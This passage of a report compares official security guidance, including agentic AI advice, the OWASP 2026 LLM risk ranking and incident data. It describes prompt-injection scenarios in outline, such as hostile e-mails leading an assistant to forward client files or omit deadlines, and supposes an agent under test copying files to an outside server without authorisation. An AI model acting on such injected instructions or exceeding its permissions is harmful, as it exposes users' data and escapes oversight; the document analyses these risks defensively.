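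The UK government described its guidelines as "practical steps" and as "outcome-focused". Bellman and van Oorschot regard these as contradictory, since a step is an action and an outcome is a result. Stating outcomes can still be useful, because it lets a manufacturer choose a method that suits its product and lets an auditor check some results directly, such as whether a resold device still holds the previous owner's data. But the reader must already know a suitable method. For details, the code of practice refers readers to the collection of 1,013 items without indicating which ones to use. The first study had found that about two-thirds of those items were not actionable.

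The two researchers advise writers to name their audience, give each topic its own item, match the detail to what readers know, and point to exactly where readers can find further steps. They also want documents to make clear whether each item is a requirement, a practice or a goal.

### What ten governments call essential

Advice for companies varies even more. *A First Look at Governments' Enterprise Security Guidance* (Ruth, Obu and colleagues, USENIX Security conference, 2025) covers 41 countries, drawn from the top ten in each of six rankings, such as cyber security and population. Five researchers searched government websites by hand and found guidance from every country except Russia, whose sites they may have been unable to reach. The United States alone had 18 general guides for organisations. Seventeen countries had published separate guidance on AI.

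For a closer comparison, the researchers chose one document from each of ten countries, each listing what that country's government considers essential. They sorted the contents into a tree with five levels: a theme, a narrower subtheme, a control, a type of detail (such as when to do something) and the detail itself. An item at the top level has a weight of 1, and the weight halves at each level below, down to 1/16. The difference between two documents is the total weight of the items that appear in only one, divided by the total weight of the items that appear in either.

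Suppose two documents both tell firms to install security patches by a deadline, but one allows 48 hours and the other two weeks. They share a theme (weight 1), a subtheme (1/2), a control (1/4) and the presence of a deadline (1/8). The two different deadlines weigh 1/16 each, which brings the total to 2. Only the deadlines are not shared, so the documents differ by 1/8 out of 2, or about 6%. If the first document also has a theme on staff training that the second lacks, the difference rises to 1.125 out of 3, or about 38%, so a missing topic counts for far more than a contradictory instruction.

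On average, the ten documents differed by 53%. Only two of the 166 controls they recommended, making backups and installing patches, appeared in all ten. The lists from the United States, Britain and Australia, which often publish joint advice, shared just 13% of their combined controls.

These figures partly reflect the documents' lengths. India's document covered 21% of the full tree and New Zealand's 71%. Even if every Indian recommendation also appeared in New Zealand's document, the two would differ by about 70%, and the largest difference between India's document and any other was 73%. A government may also leave a topic off a short list but cover it elsewhere, as six did with AI. None of the ten essential lists mentioned AI, so a small firm that read only its government's list would have found nothing about it.

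Outright contradictions are harder to explain by length. Ruth and colleagues found several:

| Question | Some governments | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Can an eight-character password be secure enough? | Britain and Ukraine accept some | The United States rejects them and recommends at least 15 characters |
| Should a password have to mix kinds of characters? | Ukraine and Singapore encourage such rules | Britain and the United States advise against them |
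| Can a firm keep backups in the cloud? | Britain and Singapore allow it | Israel and Egypt want them offline only |
| Are fingerprints and similar checks secure on their own? | Britain treats them as equivalent to a password | New Zealand does not consider them secure enough |

The researchers suspect that governments disagree partly because nobody has measured well which controls work and what they cost. This is plausible but untested. Local conditions may also justify some of the national differences. The results may not apply beyond these ten countries.

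For *Cybersecurity Guidance for Smart Homes*, Jüttner and Buchmann (2026) posed as a resident whose smart home devices had been hacked and asked ChatGPT for official sources of help in each of eleven countries. It led them to 101 websites, and they kept 35 relevant sources. Most gave general security advice or explained how to report an incident. Only two, from France and Singapore, gave steps for recovering a hacked smart home. The French plan had 12 steps. Singapore's had three, which were to disconnect the device, change its credentials or reset it, and contact the manufacturer. ChatGPT may have missed other guides, but a resident who searched the same way would have missed them too.

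### Clear advice can still be wrong

All these studies judge the text of guidance rather than its effect on security. A rule that passwords must contain letters, numbers and special characters would do well on the actionability questions, since anyone can follow it, yet two of the ten governments advise against such rules. The US list recommends at least one "pizza party" or similar social event a year for staff who secure office systems and those who secure industrial ones. That is far easier to carry out than "All keys should be managed securely", a line from the UK's IoT code, but this doesn't mean it prevents more break-ins.

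To find out whether advice works, researchers would have to compare organisations that follow it with similar ones that don't. Bellman and van Oorschot cite a study of computer users by DeKoven and colleagues, which found no strong link between ignoring common security advice and having a compromised machine. The study doesn't concern LLMs, but it is a reason not to treat a high share of actionable items as a measure of safety.

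### One guide to agents and its short versions

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the five-country guidance on agents dated 1 May 2026, is about 30 pages long and contains over 100 recommendations, according to a count reported by Mondaq. It is intended for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry, particularly organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents.

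Two weeks later, Britain's NCSC published *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (2026), a summary of under a thousand words that the business website New Business reprinted. The table compares the summary's wording with the introduction and the account of risks in the joint guidance.

| Subject | Joint guidance | NCSC summary |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Never grant "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems" | Never grant "unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems" |
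| Suitable tasks | Low-risk and non-sensitive | Low-risk |
| Prompt injection | An e-mail persuades an agent that monitors mail to download malware, or a web search brings in hostile instructions | A known weakness of language models, with a link |
| Credentials | Attackers can steal keys that never change, that several agents share or that are poorly protected | Avoid long-lived credentials |
| Permissions | If the system checks them only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an outdated approval | Limit what an agent can access, what it can do and when |
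| Monitoring | An attacker who acts through a trusted agent leaves logs that look legitimate | Look for unusual or unexpected activity |
| Connected agents | One compromised agent can affect others that trust it | Manage supply chain risk from outside components, models and tools |
| Worked scenarios | Several, including procurement, customer support and software updates | None |

The change to the rule on access is easy to overlook. The joint guidance rules out broad access, especially to sensitive data. The summary rules out only unrestricted access, and only to sensitive data or critical systems. At the accountancy firm, an assistant that can read every client file but not the payroll has broad but not unrestricted access. The owner could believe that this meets the summary's rule, but under the joint guidance the owner would have to cut the assistant's access. Dropping "non-sensitive"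 has a similar effect, because summarising the day's mail sounds low-risk even when the mail contains tax records.

The summary also leaves out the explanation of how an attack reaches an agent. An owner who doesn't already understand prompt injection will learn that the weakness exists but not that a stranger's e-mail can exploit it. The Australian checklist for small firms has the same gap.

The summary advises firms to monitor for unusual activity but omits the warning that an attack may look normal. In the procurement scenario, an organisation gives an agent wide access to its finances, e-mail and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. In the logs, this looks like a trusted agent doing what it is allowed to do, so detection takes longer. A firm that follows the summary might therefore see nothing unusual. The scenario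 suggests a different remedy, giving the agent less access.

The NCSC kept other parts well in its summary. It still asks whether a task needs AI at all or whether the firm could simplify or drop the task, and it recommends a small pilot with clear limits. As a plain test for stopping, it says an agent "is not ready for deployment" if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain what the agent does. It also asks who owns the system, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. The owner of a small firm can answer those questions without technical knowledge.

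The Australian Signals Directorate condenses the joint guidance to a few sentences on the web page that introduces it. These also limit agents to low-risk tasks without mentioning sensitivity, but they call for strong identity management, which the British list omits. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) keeps the limits on tasks and the wider rule on access. Its main change to that passage is to recommend adopting agents "cautiously" instead of "with security in mind". Readers may therefore form different ideas of what the six agencies agreed on, depending on which country's website they visit.

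### Coding the summary's eight measures

The NCSC summary ends its advice with eight "practical steps", a phrase the UK government also used for its IoT guidelines. The table below applies the questions from the IoT study to these steps. The categories are one reader's judgement and do not come from any of the studies.

| Measure | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Apply least privilege | Principle | It gives a general rule; the UK's IoT guideline on least privilege was coded in the same way |
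| Limit scope | General policy | It names no setting or tool |
| Avoid long-lived credentials | Practice for an IT specialist | It tells the reader to use temporary credentials and revoke elevated access after the task |
| Use secure defaults | Unfocused | It combines configuration, protocols and validation |
| Understand dependencies | Outcome | "Manage supply chain risk" is a goal |
| Monitor behaviour | Incompletely specified practice | It doesn't explain which records to check, how often or for what |
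| Threat-model the deployment | Incompletely specified practice, or practice for a security expert | It names a method whose steps only an expert is likely to know |
| Plan for incidents | Outcome | It lists what a response plan should cover but not what to do |

Of the eight measures, one is clearly actionable, and a second is actionable if the reader is a security expert. None is written for an end user. A percentage would mean little with so few measures. Two practised coders disagreed on a fifth of the IoT items, so another reader might well change one or two rows.

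The summary does refer readers to the joint guidance for details. By Barrera and colleagues' definition, a reference can make an item actionable if it leads to clear steps. But the NCSC refers to the whole document, so an owner who wants to know how to monitor an agent has to find the relevant advice among more than 100 recommendations. Linking each measure to the right page would help and would add almost nothing to the length.

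The summary may also be meant as a warning. A manager deciding whether to allow agents at all needs a short warning more than instructions, and the questions about ownership suit that reader. The label "practical steps" leads readers to expect actions they can carry out.

Barrera and colleagues suggest that writers use the questions on their own drafts. Their example is "encrypt stored passwords", which names a technique but gives no steps. A writer can fix it by specifying the algorithm and how to use it. For the accountancy firm, "Monitor behaviour" could become: "Every Friday, open the assistant's log and check each message it sent outside the firm. If you don't recognise one, disconnect the assistant from the mailbox and call the vendor." This invented version is for an end user and works only if the product keeps such a log. It is also much narrower than the original, since it would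 not reveal that the assistant had deleted a file or written a false summary. Covering those as well would take more lines, and the guidance summary would soon no longer be short.

### What the August advice added

On 20 August the NCSC published interim advice after several incidents in which AI models had acted without authorisation or in unintended ways. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the advice, which formal guidance will eventually replace, recommends sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access. It also recommends that firms first work out how much autonomy a system needs. The May summary had already covered oversight and access, but it did not mention sandboxing or deciding how much autonomy to give a system.

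Sandboxing is a more specific instruction than "Limit scope" because it names a technique. It would probably still count as an incompletely specified practice unless the reader learns what to put in the sandbox and which connections to block.

ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, from the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, describes what appears to be the same post. The intended readers are people in organisations of all sizes who build the environments in which agents run. The measures include threat modelling and careful prompting. Careful prompting may prevent misunderstandings, but it depends on the model following its instructions, which a prompt injection undermines. The accountancy firm's owner might well hear of the advice through ICAEW, but a firm that buys a finished assistant doesn't build its environment, so the owner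 would need to ask the vendor about most of the measures.

### Who the October incident practices leave out

The October 2026 incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA have a much narrower audience, the developers of the most advanced models. The TechRadar column mentioned earlier criticizes the practices for not addressing outside victims, such as a company whose servers an agent attacks during a test, and for excluding actions caused by prompt injection from their definition of "control incident."

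The first omission matters most to victims. The developer can stop the test and examine the agent's records, while the company under attack sees only strange traffic. The company needs to know whom to call, what evidence to keep, and what it can ask the developer to disclose. The smart-home residents had a similar problem, since they could find plenty of advice on prevention but little on recovery.

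The second omission affects developers themselves. If an agent under evaluation reads a web page and then starts copying files to an outside server, it may have followed a hidden instruction on the page or pursued its task in a way nobody intended. The developer often can't tell which in the first few hours. A definition based on the cause is hard to apply until the cause is known, although the first steps, such as cutting the connection and saving the logs, are the same in both cases.

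There are still good reasons for a narrow scope. Only the developer can pause a training run or withdraw a model's access to tools, and instructions for developers can be more specific than instructions for everyone. Bellman and van Oorschot also recommend naming the audience. Prompt injection usually involves an outside attacker, and companies already have procedures for attackers. If the term covered both ordinary attacks and an agent's own unauthorised conduct, developers might count them together and learn less about either.

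A document with a narrow scope can still direct other readers to advice elsewhere. On 11 August the Australian Signals Directorate published some advice for potential victims, telling organisations that develop websites and online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and check who is using their services, and referring them to its guidance on AI-enabled attacks. This advice is mostly about prevention, so the October practices could add a short page for outsiders dealing with an attack already under way, with a contact at the developer, a list of records to save, and a reminder to start the response before anyone knows whether prompt injection was the cause.

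## How the leading risk list compares with recorded incidents

Readers need to know what goes wrong in practice to judge which document is right about the danger, because comparing documents only shows where they disagree. In 2026, OWASP checked its list against incident records for the first time, and the risk its experts ranked first was rare in those records.

### How OWASP made the ranking

Earlier editions relied on expert opinion. According to the introduction to version 1.1, project members wrote up 43 possible threats in 2023 and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting. Small teams then revised each entry, and the public could comment. Wilson, the project leader, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the risks were purely theoretical when the first list came out.

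For the 2026 edition, the project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI. It then built classifiers, which are programs that assign each record to a category. Only 6,639 records had enough detail to classify, so the project excluded the other 1,075 (14%). Practitioners still voted, and their votes counted for three-quarters of the result. In Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project leads defend the records' low weight by saying that "one noisy year of data does not get to overturn the judgment" of people who do the work.

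The table gives the order that SC Media and Invicti report.

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input makes the model behave in a way the developer did not intend |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals confidential data |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs |
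| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | An attacker tampers with a model, data set or other outside component |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | An attacker plants bad data where the model learns or looks things up |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Requests use so much computing that the service fails or the bill soars |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A person or program acts on a believable but wrong answer |
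| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Someone extracts instructions or other text that users should not see |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the document search behind the model let attackers plant or extract content |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software runs or displays the model's output without checking it |

Prompt injection came first in the vote for OWASP's top ten risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the list on recorded incidents alone. Misinformation showed the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom in the vote but near the top in recorded incidents. Both the vote and the incident records supported a higher position for excessive agency.

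Reports of the new list differ on several details. ReversingLabs says that misinformation and unbounded consumption moved to "the sixth and seventh spots", which is the reverse of their actual order. Help Net Security attributes the rise of unbounded consumption to voters, while Superblocks's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a software company's guide, attributes it to the incident data. Invicti says that the vote and the incident records fully agree only on sensitive information disclosure, then says they agree most clearly on excessive agency. It also calls the rise of excessive agency the biggest on the list, although excessive agency climbed three places and unbounded consumption climbed four.

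Most of these errors are minor for a developer. The disagreement about unbounded consumption matters more, because a company deciding whether to pay for spending limits would want to know whether the higher rank reflects recorded losses or practitioners' worries.

### Working the weights

The weights of 75% and 25% do not settle the order on their own. It also depends on what OWASP multiplied by them.

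Suppose OWASP had averaged plain ranks, with the lowest result winning. Prompt injection was first in the vote and at best eleventh in the records, which gives

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

A risk that came second in both the vote and the records would score 2 and finish first. Injection could stay ahead of the risk voted second only if that risk came ninth or lower in the records (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 9 = 3.75). Infosecurity Magazine reports that the vote and the records correspond closely for sensitive information disclosure, which finished second overall. If voters also placed it second, plain ranks can't have produced the published list, because it would have finished ahead of injection.

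First place could depend on how strongly voters preferred prompt injection to disclosure, which a list of ranks doesn't show. As an invented example, suppose each risk receives up to 100 points from the vote and up to 100 from the records, and the vote counts for 75% of the combined score. If injection gets 100 from the vote and 5 from the records, its combined score is 76.25. If disclosure gets 70 and 90, its combined score is 75, and injection stays first. If voters give disclosure 80 instead of 70, its score rises to 82.5 and it takes first place. In general, injection stays ahead as long as its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in the records.

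If Invicti compared scores rather than rankings, that would also explain why it calls the gap for misinformation the widest on the list. In the rankings, the gap for injection is at least ten places, and the gap for misinformation could be wider only if voters had ranked it twelfth or lower.

ReversingLabs, Help Net Security and Invicti report the weights but not the formula. According to ReversingLabs, the project leads say the balance between votes and data determines every final rank. If so, no editor moved prompt injection back to the top afterwards. Someone still had to decide how to put votes and record counts on a common scale, and that decision may have affected the ranking as much as the weights did.

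It is reasonable to trust the vote more than the incident records, because databases have gaps, classifiers make mistakes, and attackers may change their methods within months. But OWASP has told practitioners since 2023 that prompt injection is the leading risk, and some may vote for it partly for that reason, though nobody has tested this. Adding two columns to the published list, one for the vote rank and one for the record rank, would let readers judge for themselves.

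Advait Patel, who created a security tool for OWASP, told ReversingLabs that one source measures practitioners' concerns and the other measures actual harm. If he is right, the combined figure is hard to interpret, because a risk in the middle of the list could be one that everyone considers moderate or one that experts dismiss even though it repeatedly harms people. Misinformation, ranked seventh, appears to be the second kind.

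### Why the records contain so few injections

OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect". It writes in the 2026 list, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database."

Others have repeated the explanation with more certainty. Invicti writes that "low incident counts mean the defenses are working". DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), a French-language summary, attributes the near-absence of injection to the many preventive filters companies have installed. A reader could take that as evidence for buying a filter, although the list's main advice is to assume that the model will be fooled.

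Several things have to happen before a successful injection appears in a public count:

recorded injections = attempts × share that succeed × share that someone notices × share that becomes public × share that the database files under injection

The defence effect concerns only the second factor. As an invented example, suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts, 2% succeed, and the database files all 20 successes under injection. Now suppose they make 100,000 attempts and 2% succeed, which is 2,000 successful attacks. If victims notice a fifth of them, a tenth of those become public, and the database files half of those under injection, it again has 20 records, despite a hundred times as many successful attacks.

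Some evidence supports OWASP's view. *AutoDojo* showed that recent models resist fixed attacks well, and most hostile text on the web is probably fixed, because attackers can't see how each assistant responds. A firm may therefore be safer than it was in 2023 without having done anything itself.

Wilson's other remarks fit the explanation less well. He told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are getting better at detecting them. This claim and the explanation can both be true if firms have limited what a deceived model can do. Many injections would then work, but permission limits, rather than filters, would keep them from causing harm worth recording.

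Anyone who credits good defences for the low number of recorded injections also has to explain why other well-defended risks are common in the records. Companies were working to prevent data leaks long before language models existed, yet disclosure ranks high on both measures. The argument would also support ranking injection first whatever the records contained, because many injections would have confirmed the vote and OWASP takes few as a sign of good defence. The argument therefore needs a separate test before it can count as evidence.

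Missed attacks are at least as plausible a cause. An agent can hide an attack from its user, as in the competition described at the start, and the five-country guidance warned that the agent's logs may still look legitimate. A small firm whose assistant forwards one client file may never notice, and so never report it.

Victims who do notice often have little reason to tell the public. In many countries, an accountancy firm would have to inform the people whose data leaked, but it would not have to publish the hostile e-mail. The European Union's newest reporting duty, which began on 11 September 2026, may not help much. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as "aimed elsewhere". The duty, part of the Cyber Resilience Act, requires manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting, but does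 not cover firms that merely use an assistant.

Even a publicly reported incident may appear under another heading. OWASP arranges its ten risks in a diagram of three rings. The outer ring contains the entry points: prompt injection, supply chain and poisoning. The middle ring contains four weaknesses that make an attack worse, including excessive agency. The centre contains the final effects: disclosure, unbounded consumption and misinformation.

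A victim usually sees the consequence of an attack before its cause. If a hidden instruction makes an assistant send out a tax return, the firm sees a leaked tax return. If the instruction makes the assistant leave a deadline out of a summary, the firm sees a bad summary and will probably blame the model. A classifier working from the firm's account could reasonably label the first case disclosure and the second misinformation. Both risks rank high in the records, as we would expect if people file incidents by consequence. This isn't proof, because models also leak data and give wrong answers without any attacker.

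OWASP could examine this with records it already has. Two people could read a few hundred of them, noting the cause and the consequence separately and marking the cause as unknown where the text doesn't give one. If many of the disclosure records have an unknown cause, the low count for injection is weak evidence that injection is rare. The readers should also check the 1,075 records that lacked detail, because a short report is more likely to describe what happened than how.

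### Attackers may prefer an easier way in

The remaining possibility is that few attackers bother with prompt injection. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) described a similar gap before OWASP published its first list. Many academic attacks depended on calculating gradients, which show which small change to an input will affect a model's answer most. The paper argues, from three case studies and a review of research at leading security conferences, that real attackers mostly get past machine-learning systems with simple tricks, and that companies have therefore not made defences against the academic attacks a priority.

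The case studies concern systems such as phishing detectors, so they apply to language models only by analogy. Apruzzese and colleagues found that attackers did without the kind of work involved in an adaptive attack that needs thousands of queries and plenty of computing power. This is a reason to doubt that the most elaborate attacks are common, but it doesn't show that plain injections are rare. Adding a sentence to an e-mail to make an assistant forward a file takes almost no effort, and is the kind of simple trick that Apruzzese and colleagues would expect criminals to try.

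They also want threat models to include cost. A stranger who wants to steal a client's tax return can write to the assistant or send an employee a fake login page. The fake login page is familiar, works against firms without an assistant, and may give access to the whole mailbox. As long as it remains cheap, some criminals will have no reason to switch to attacking assistants. That could change quickly once more firms let assistants read and send mail, so a low count of incidents in past years is weak evidence about next year.

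The scan that Damianakis and Psounis cite found prompt injections at about one web address in 100,000, so people are evidently planting them. That figure doesn't show how many of these people wanted to steal anything or how many assistants followed the injected instructions.

Each explanation predicts something different, so better data could separate them:

| Explanation for the low count | What should then be true | Data that would help |
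|---|---|---|
| Defences work | Attempts are common, and poorly defended systems suffer far more successes than well-defended ones | Blocked and successful attempts at comparable firms with different defences |
| Victims miss the attacks | Old logs contain successful injections that nobody reported | A careful search of a random sample of agent logs |
| Victims keep quiet | Confidential files contain many more cases than public ones | Anonymous totals from insurers, regulators and firms that investigate break-ins |
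| Databases file by consequence | Many records of leaks and wrong answers began with an injection | A second reading that records cause and consequence separately |
| Attackers prefer other methods | Even unprotected systems receive few serious attempts | Decoy mailboxes with assistants that read whatever arrives |

Several of these readings may be true. Only the second can be checked against records that are already public. Checking the others would require firms to share logs or researchers to set up decoys. A vendor that publishes how many attacks it blocked would also have to explain how it identified them.

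### What an incident collection counts

Cyber Security News overstates what the sources can support when it describes OWASP's comparison as one between perceived threats and "active production exploitation". A vulnerability database lists flaws in products, whether or not anyone has used them in an attack. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, counts once however many companies were exposed to it. Mistakes in a firm's own set-up, such as connecting a model to its mailbox with overly broad permissions, rarely get an entry.

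The AI Incident Database collects reports, largely from the press, of harm or near-harm in which an AI system played a part. It is therefore more likely to include events that journalists can see and explain. For example, a lawyer citing invented court cases is more likely to be recorded than a quiet theft from a small firm, because the lawyer's mistake makes a good story and the judge's order provides the evidence.

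MITRE ATLAS publishes case studies that break an attack down into steps. Some describe real incidents, and others exercises in which researchers attacked a system to see what was possible. It is the most useful of the three for learning how an injection leads to a data leak, since it keeps the cause, the route and the effect together. But its editors choose instructive cases, so the number of case studies doesn't measure how often such attacks happen.

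One large public data set combines such sources. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, its description on the Python software site PyPI, lists four kinds of entry: real attacks, published flaws, attacks that researchers demonstrated, and findings from security tests. The data set includes all the ATLAS case studies, the security-related part of the AI Incident Database, and one entry for each attack probe in garak, the scanner mentioned earlier. A probe is a test that someone wrote, and it can exist without anyone having been attacked.

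The announcement of *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, gives a total of 7,725 entries. That is close to OWASP's 7,714, but the data set's description doesn't present it as the basis for the ranking, and the similarity may be a coincidence. The "incidents" include research and red-team entries as well as real-world ones, so the total is not a count of real attacks. The data set labels entries by type and by how carefully someone has checked them, so users can select only the real attacks.

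Every entry must have a public web address as evidence, which keeps out rumours but also every case that a victim settled in private. When two sources describe the same event, the software merges them and keeps the higher severity rating. Keeping the higher rating makes sense for a warning system but would inflate an estimate of typical damage.

A risk's rank can change with the mix of sources, even if the risk itself has not become more or less common. As an invented example, suppose misinformation accounts for 5% of the records in vulnerability databases and 40% of those in a harm database. If 6,000 of OWASP's 6,639 records came from vulnerability databases and 639 from the harm database, about 556 (8%) would concern misinformation. If the split were 3,000 and 3,639, about 1,606 (24%) would. Misinformation's high rank in the actual records may partly reflect how many of them came from the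 harm database.

Misinformation is still not a minor risk. In an example from Invicti, a coding assistant reports a serious flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. If the assistant could also change the software, it might try to fix code that already works. The records at least show that wrong answers cause trouble often enough for people to write about it, and voters seem to have underrated this.

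### Using the ranking in a small firm

The list averages over very different organisations, so even if its order were perfect, the owner of the accountancy firm would be mistaken to start at the top and stop when the money runs out. For example, a firm that pays a fixed monthly fee for its assistant has less to fear from unbounded consumption than a company that pays for every request.

OWASP's ring diagram suggests a better order of work. Attacks move from the outer ring towards the centre, but defenders are supposed to start at the centre by deciding which effects they can't accept. For the accountancy firm, these are a leaked client file and a missed filing date. The owner can then work outwards by asking what could cause either one.

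The relevant risk for the leaked file is excessive agency, which both the vote and the incident records support ranking higher. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that sells login software, told ReversingLabs that a breach becomes "a log entry" if the agent can reach only one record instead of the whole database. That understates the harm if the record is a tax return, but the limit still protects every other client. It also helps whether the cause is a hostile e-mail, a faulty add-on or the model's own mistake, so the owner doesn't have to know which explanation for the low injection count is right.

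Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, objects to this emphasis. He argues in the same article that systems need enough freedom to find and repair their own security flaws, and that the industry will respond to the new list by adding more approval steps. His point about approvals is fair, since people get tired of them. His argument about self-repair applies to systems that maintain their own software, not to an assistant that summarises mail.

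Limits on permissions, like the Rule of Two, do not prevent the missed filing date. To catch that error, the firm has to keep a list of deadlines that doesn't depend on the assistant's summaries and check the summaries against it every week. A reader who follows the ranking would address this risk seventh, although it may do the firm the most harm.

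## What writers, practitioners and readers of advice report

The weekly deadline check protects the accountancy firm only if someone carries it out. Researchers have interviewed people who write security advice, surveyed companies that build machine-learning systems, and watched ordinary people try to follow official instructions. Almost all of this work concerns other technology, so it applies to LLM guidance by analogy. Much of it also relies on people's accounts of their own behavior, which can differ from what they do.

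### How writers choose what to include

*Who Comes Up with this Stuff?* (Neil, Sri Ramulu et al., 2023) reports interviews with 21 people who write security advice for the general public. Twelve were freelancers, six worked for universities and three worked in industry. The interviews ended in March 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The writers described a similar process in which they gather information, draft the advice with help from colleagues, send it to senior staff for approval and publish it. Some choose topics by listing an organisation's devices, connections and weak points, and others by looking for gaps in its existing advice.

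All but one also drew on outside sources, mostly laws, standards and government publications. They named 20 sources, but only five came up in six or more interviews. Neil and colleagues point out that if one of these sources is badly focused or meant for experts, advice based on it may have the same problem. For example, someone who copied the definition of prompt injection from OWASP's 2025 list would also copy its misleading reference to "user prompts".

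Recent events also influence what writers prioritize. Thirteen writers gave priority to current incidents or trends, and 16 said they updated their advice in response to them. Ten put online fraud first and five mentioned passwords. No more than four people named any of the 12 other priorities. The NCSC's August advice on agents was also a response to several incidents.

Seventeen writers submitted their drafts to senior staff, and 18 worked with other departments, most often security or marketing. Neil and colleagues had suspected that lawyers were one reason for long lists of advice, because an organisation might cover every topic to limit its liability. Seven writers said lawyers were involved, seven said occasionally, and the rest either said lawyers were not involved or didn't know. The researchers concluded that lawyers influence the content but do not explain its breadth.

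The writers rarely mentioned asking intended readers for their views. Twenty said they tried to make their advice usable, but they used nine different methods. The most common, simplifying the language, came up in eight interviews. Six writers asked themselves whether they could follow the advice, but that is a poor test of whether a business owner who has never opened the settings page could follow it.

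Twenty writers also said that a help desk or similar team could answer readers' questions. A small accountancy firm may have no such team. Even where one exists, a reader who has misunderstood the advice may not realise they need to ask.

### Why lists of advice keep growing

Neil and colleagues asked the writers what advice they gave low priority or left out, and most had little to say. Four mentioned advice about obsolete technology. A few said they would leave out impractical or very technical advice, at least one of them reluctantly.

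A new incident prompts writers to add advice, but no comparable event prompts them to remove it. The writers knew that old pages needed attention. "Somebody needs to be looking through the pages," said one university employee, who admitted that the team was not good at this. Writers may also risk more blame for deleting a warning than for keeping it, since they could be held responsible for the next attack, while few readers complain about one extra line. Neil and colleagues did not test that explanation. Their own explanation is that writers see a huge range of possible attacks and may overlook how much effort a comprehensive list requires of readers.

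In 2020 Redmiles and colleagues evaluated 374 pieces of security advice from the web. According to Neil and colleagues, experts considered 89% of them useful and placed 118 different behaviours among the "top 5" things users should do. Users and experts found most of the advice understandable and actionable, but neither group could agree on what to prioritise.

The IoT coders, who found only about a third of advice actionable, looked for usable steps in the text, while Redmiles and colleagues asked people how hard they thought the advice would be to follow. This difference may explain why the findings seem to conflict. Neither group observed people trying to follow the advice.

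Neil and colleagues recommend that writers review their advice on a schedule, agree on a core set of lasting topics, and ask readers early what problems they have and whether they are getting too much advice. They also want researchers to develop a method for deciding what to leave out. These suggestions are reasonable, but nobody has shown that they improve security. The study relied on the writers' own accounts, and more than half of the writers were freelancers, so the findings may not apply to the agencies that publish LLM guidance.

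OWASP's top ten avoids some of the problem of overlong checklists because a new risk can enter only if another leaves or the two merge. The five-country guidance on agents has no such limit and is much longer. A writer shortening a checklist for LLM applications could start by cutting any advice to block particular phrases, since attackers can easily reword them.

### What practitioners say they fear

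Before LLM applications were common, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations about attacks on machine-learning systems for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. Ten organisations said data poisoning would do the most harm, and six chose model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model by sending it many queries. Only two chose adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a model give a wrong answer, although these dominated academic research. The published votes total 29, one more than the number of organisations, so the counts are approximate.

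Kumar and colleagues suggest that firms worried about poisoning because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had manipulated into posting offensive messages. One financial company mentioned Tay by name. If Kumar and colleagues are right, well-known incidents influence practitioners' fears, as they do writers' choice of topics.

All 28 organisations said AI security was important to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools. One analyst was more concerned about targeted phishing and malware, and said attacks on models looked "futuristic". The analyst's view fits the later argument by Apruzzese and colleagues that real attackers mostly use simple tricks.

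Some security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning software was already resistant to attack because large companies had released it. Customers of hosted models also expected the provider to handle security. A small firm could easily make the same assumption about an assistant built on a well-known LLM. The provider can make the model more resistant, but the firm decides which client files to connect to it.

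Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European start-ups for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2021) and asked them to draw their systems and possible attacks. The participants often mixed attacks on models with ordinary security problems, which concerned the researchers. Someone might start with inputs that fool a model and end with cryptographic keys. Participants also thought about the whole workflow, whereas most research examined a model on its own. This broader view would help someone securing an agent, because much of the danger comes from the agent's tools and permissions.

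In a larger survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether they had experienced a "circumvention" of their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but only five described an attack on machine learning itself, three involving inputs that misled a model and two involving poisoning. Two of the three misleading inputs involved self-driving vehicles, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In one of the poisoning cases, workers who labelled training data feared losing their jobs to automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. The other descriptions concerned data breaches or ordinary attacks, or were too vague to classify. Reporting that 17% of practitioners had suffered attacks on their models would therefore be misleading.

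The survey also included a made-up attack, in which altered training data would delete a model that nobody had trained yet. Participants rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern. Someone's rating of a threat therefore does not show that they understand it.

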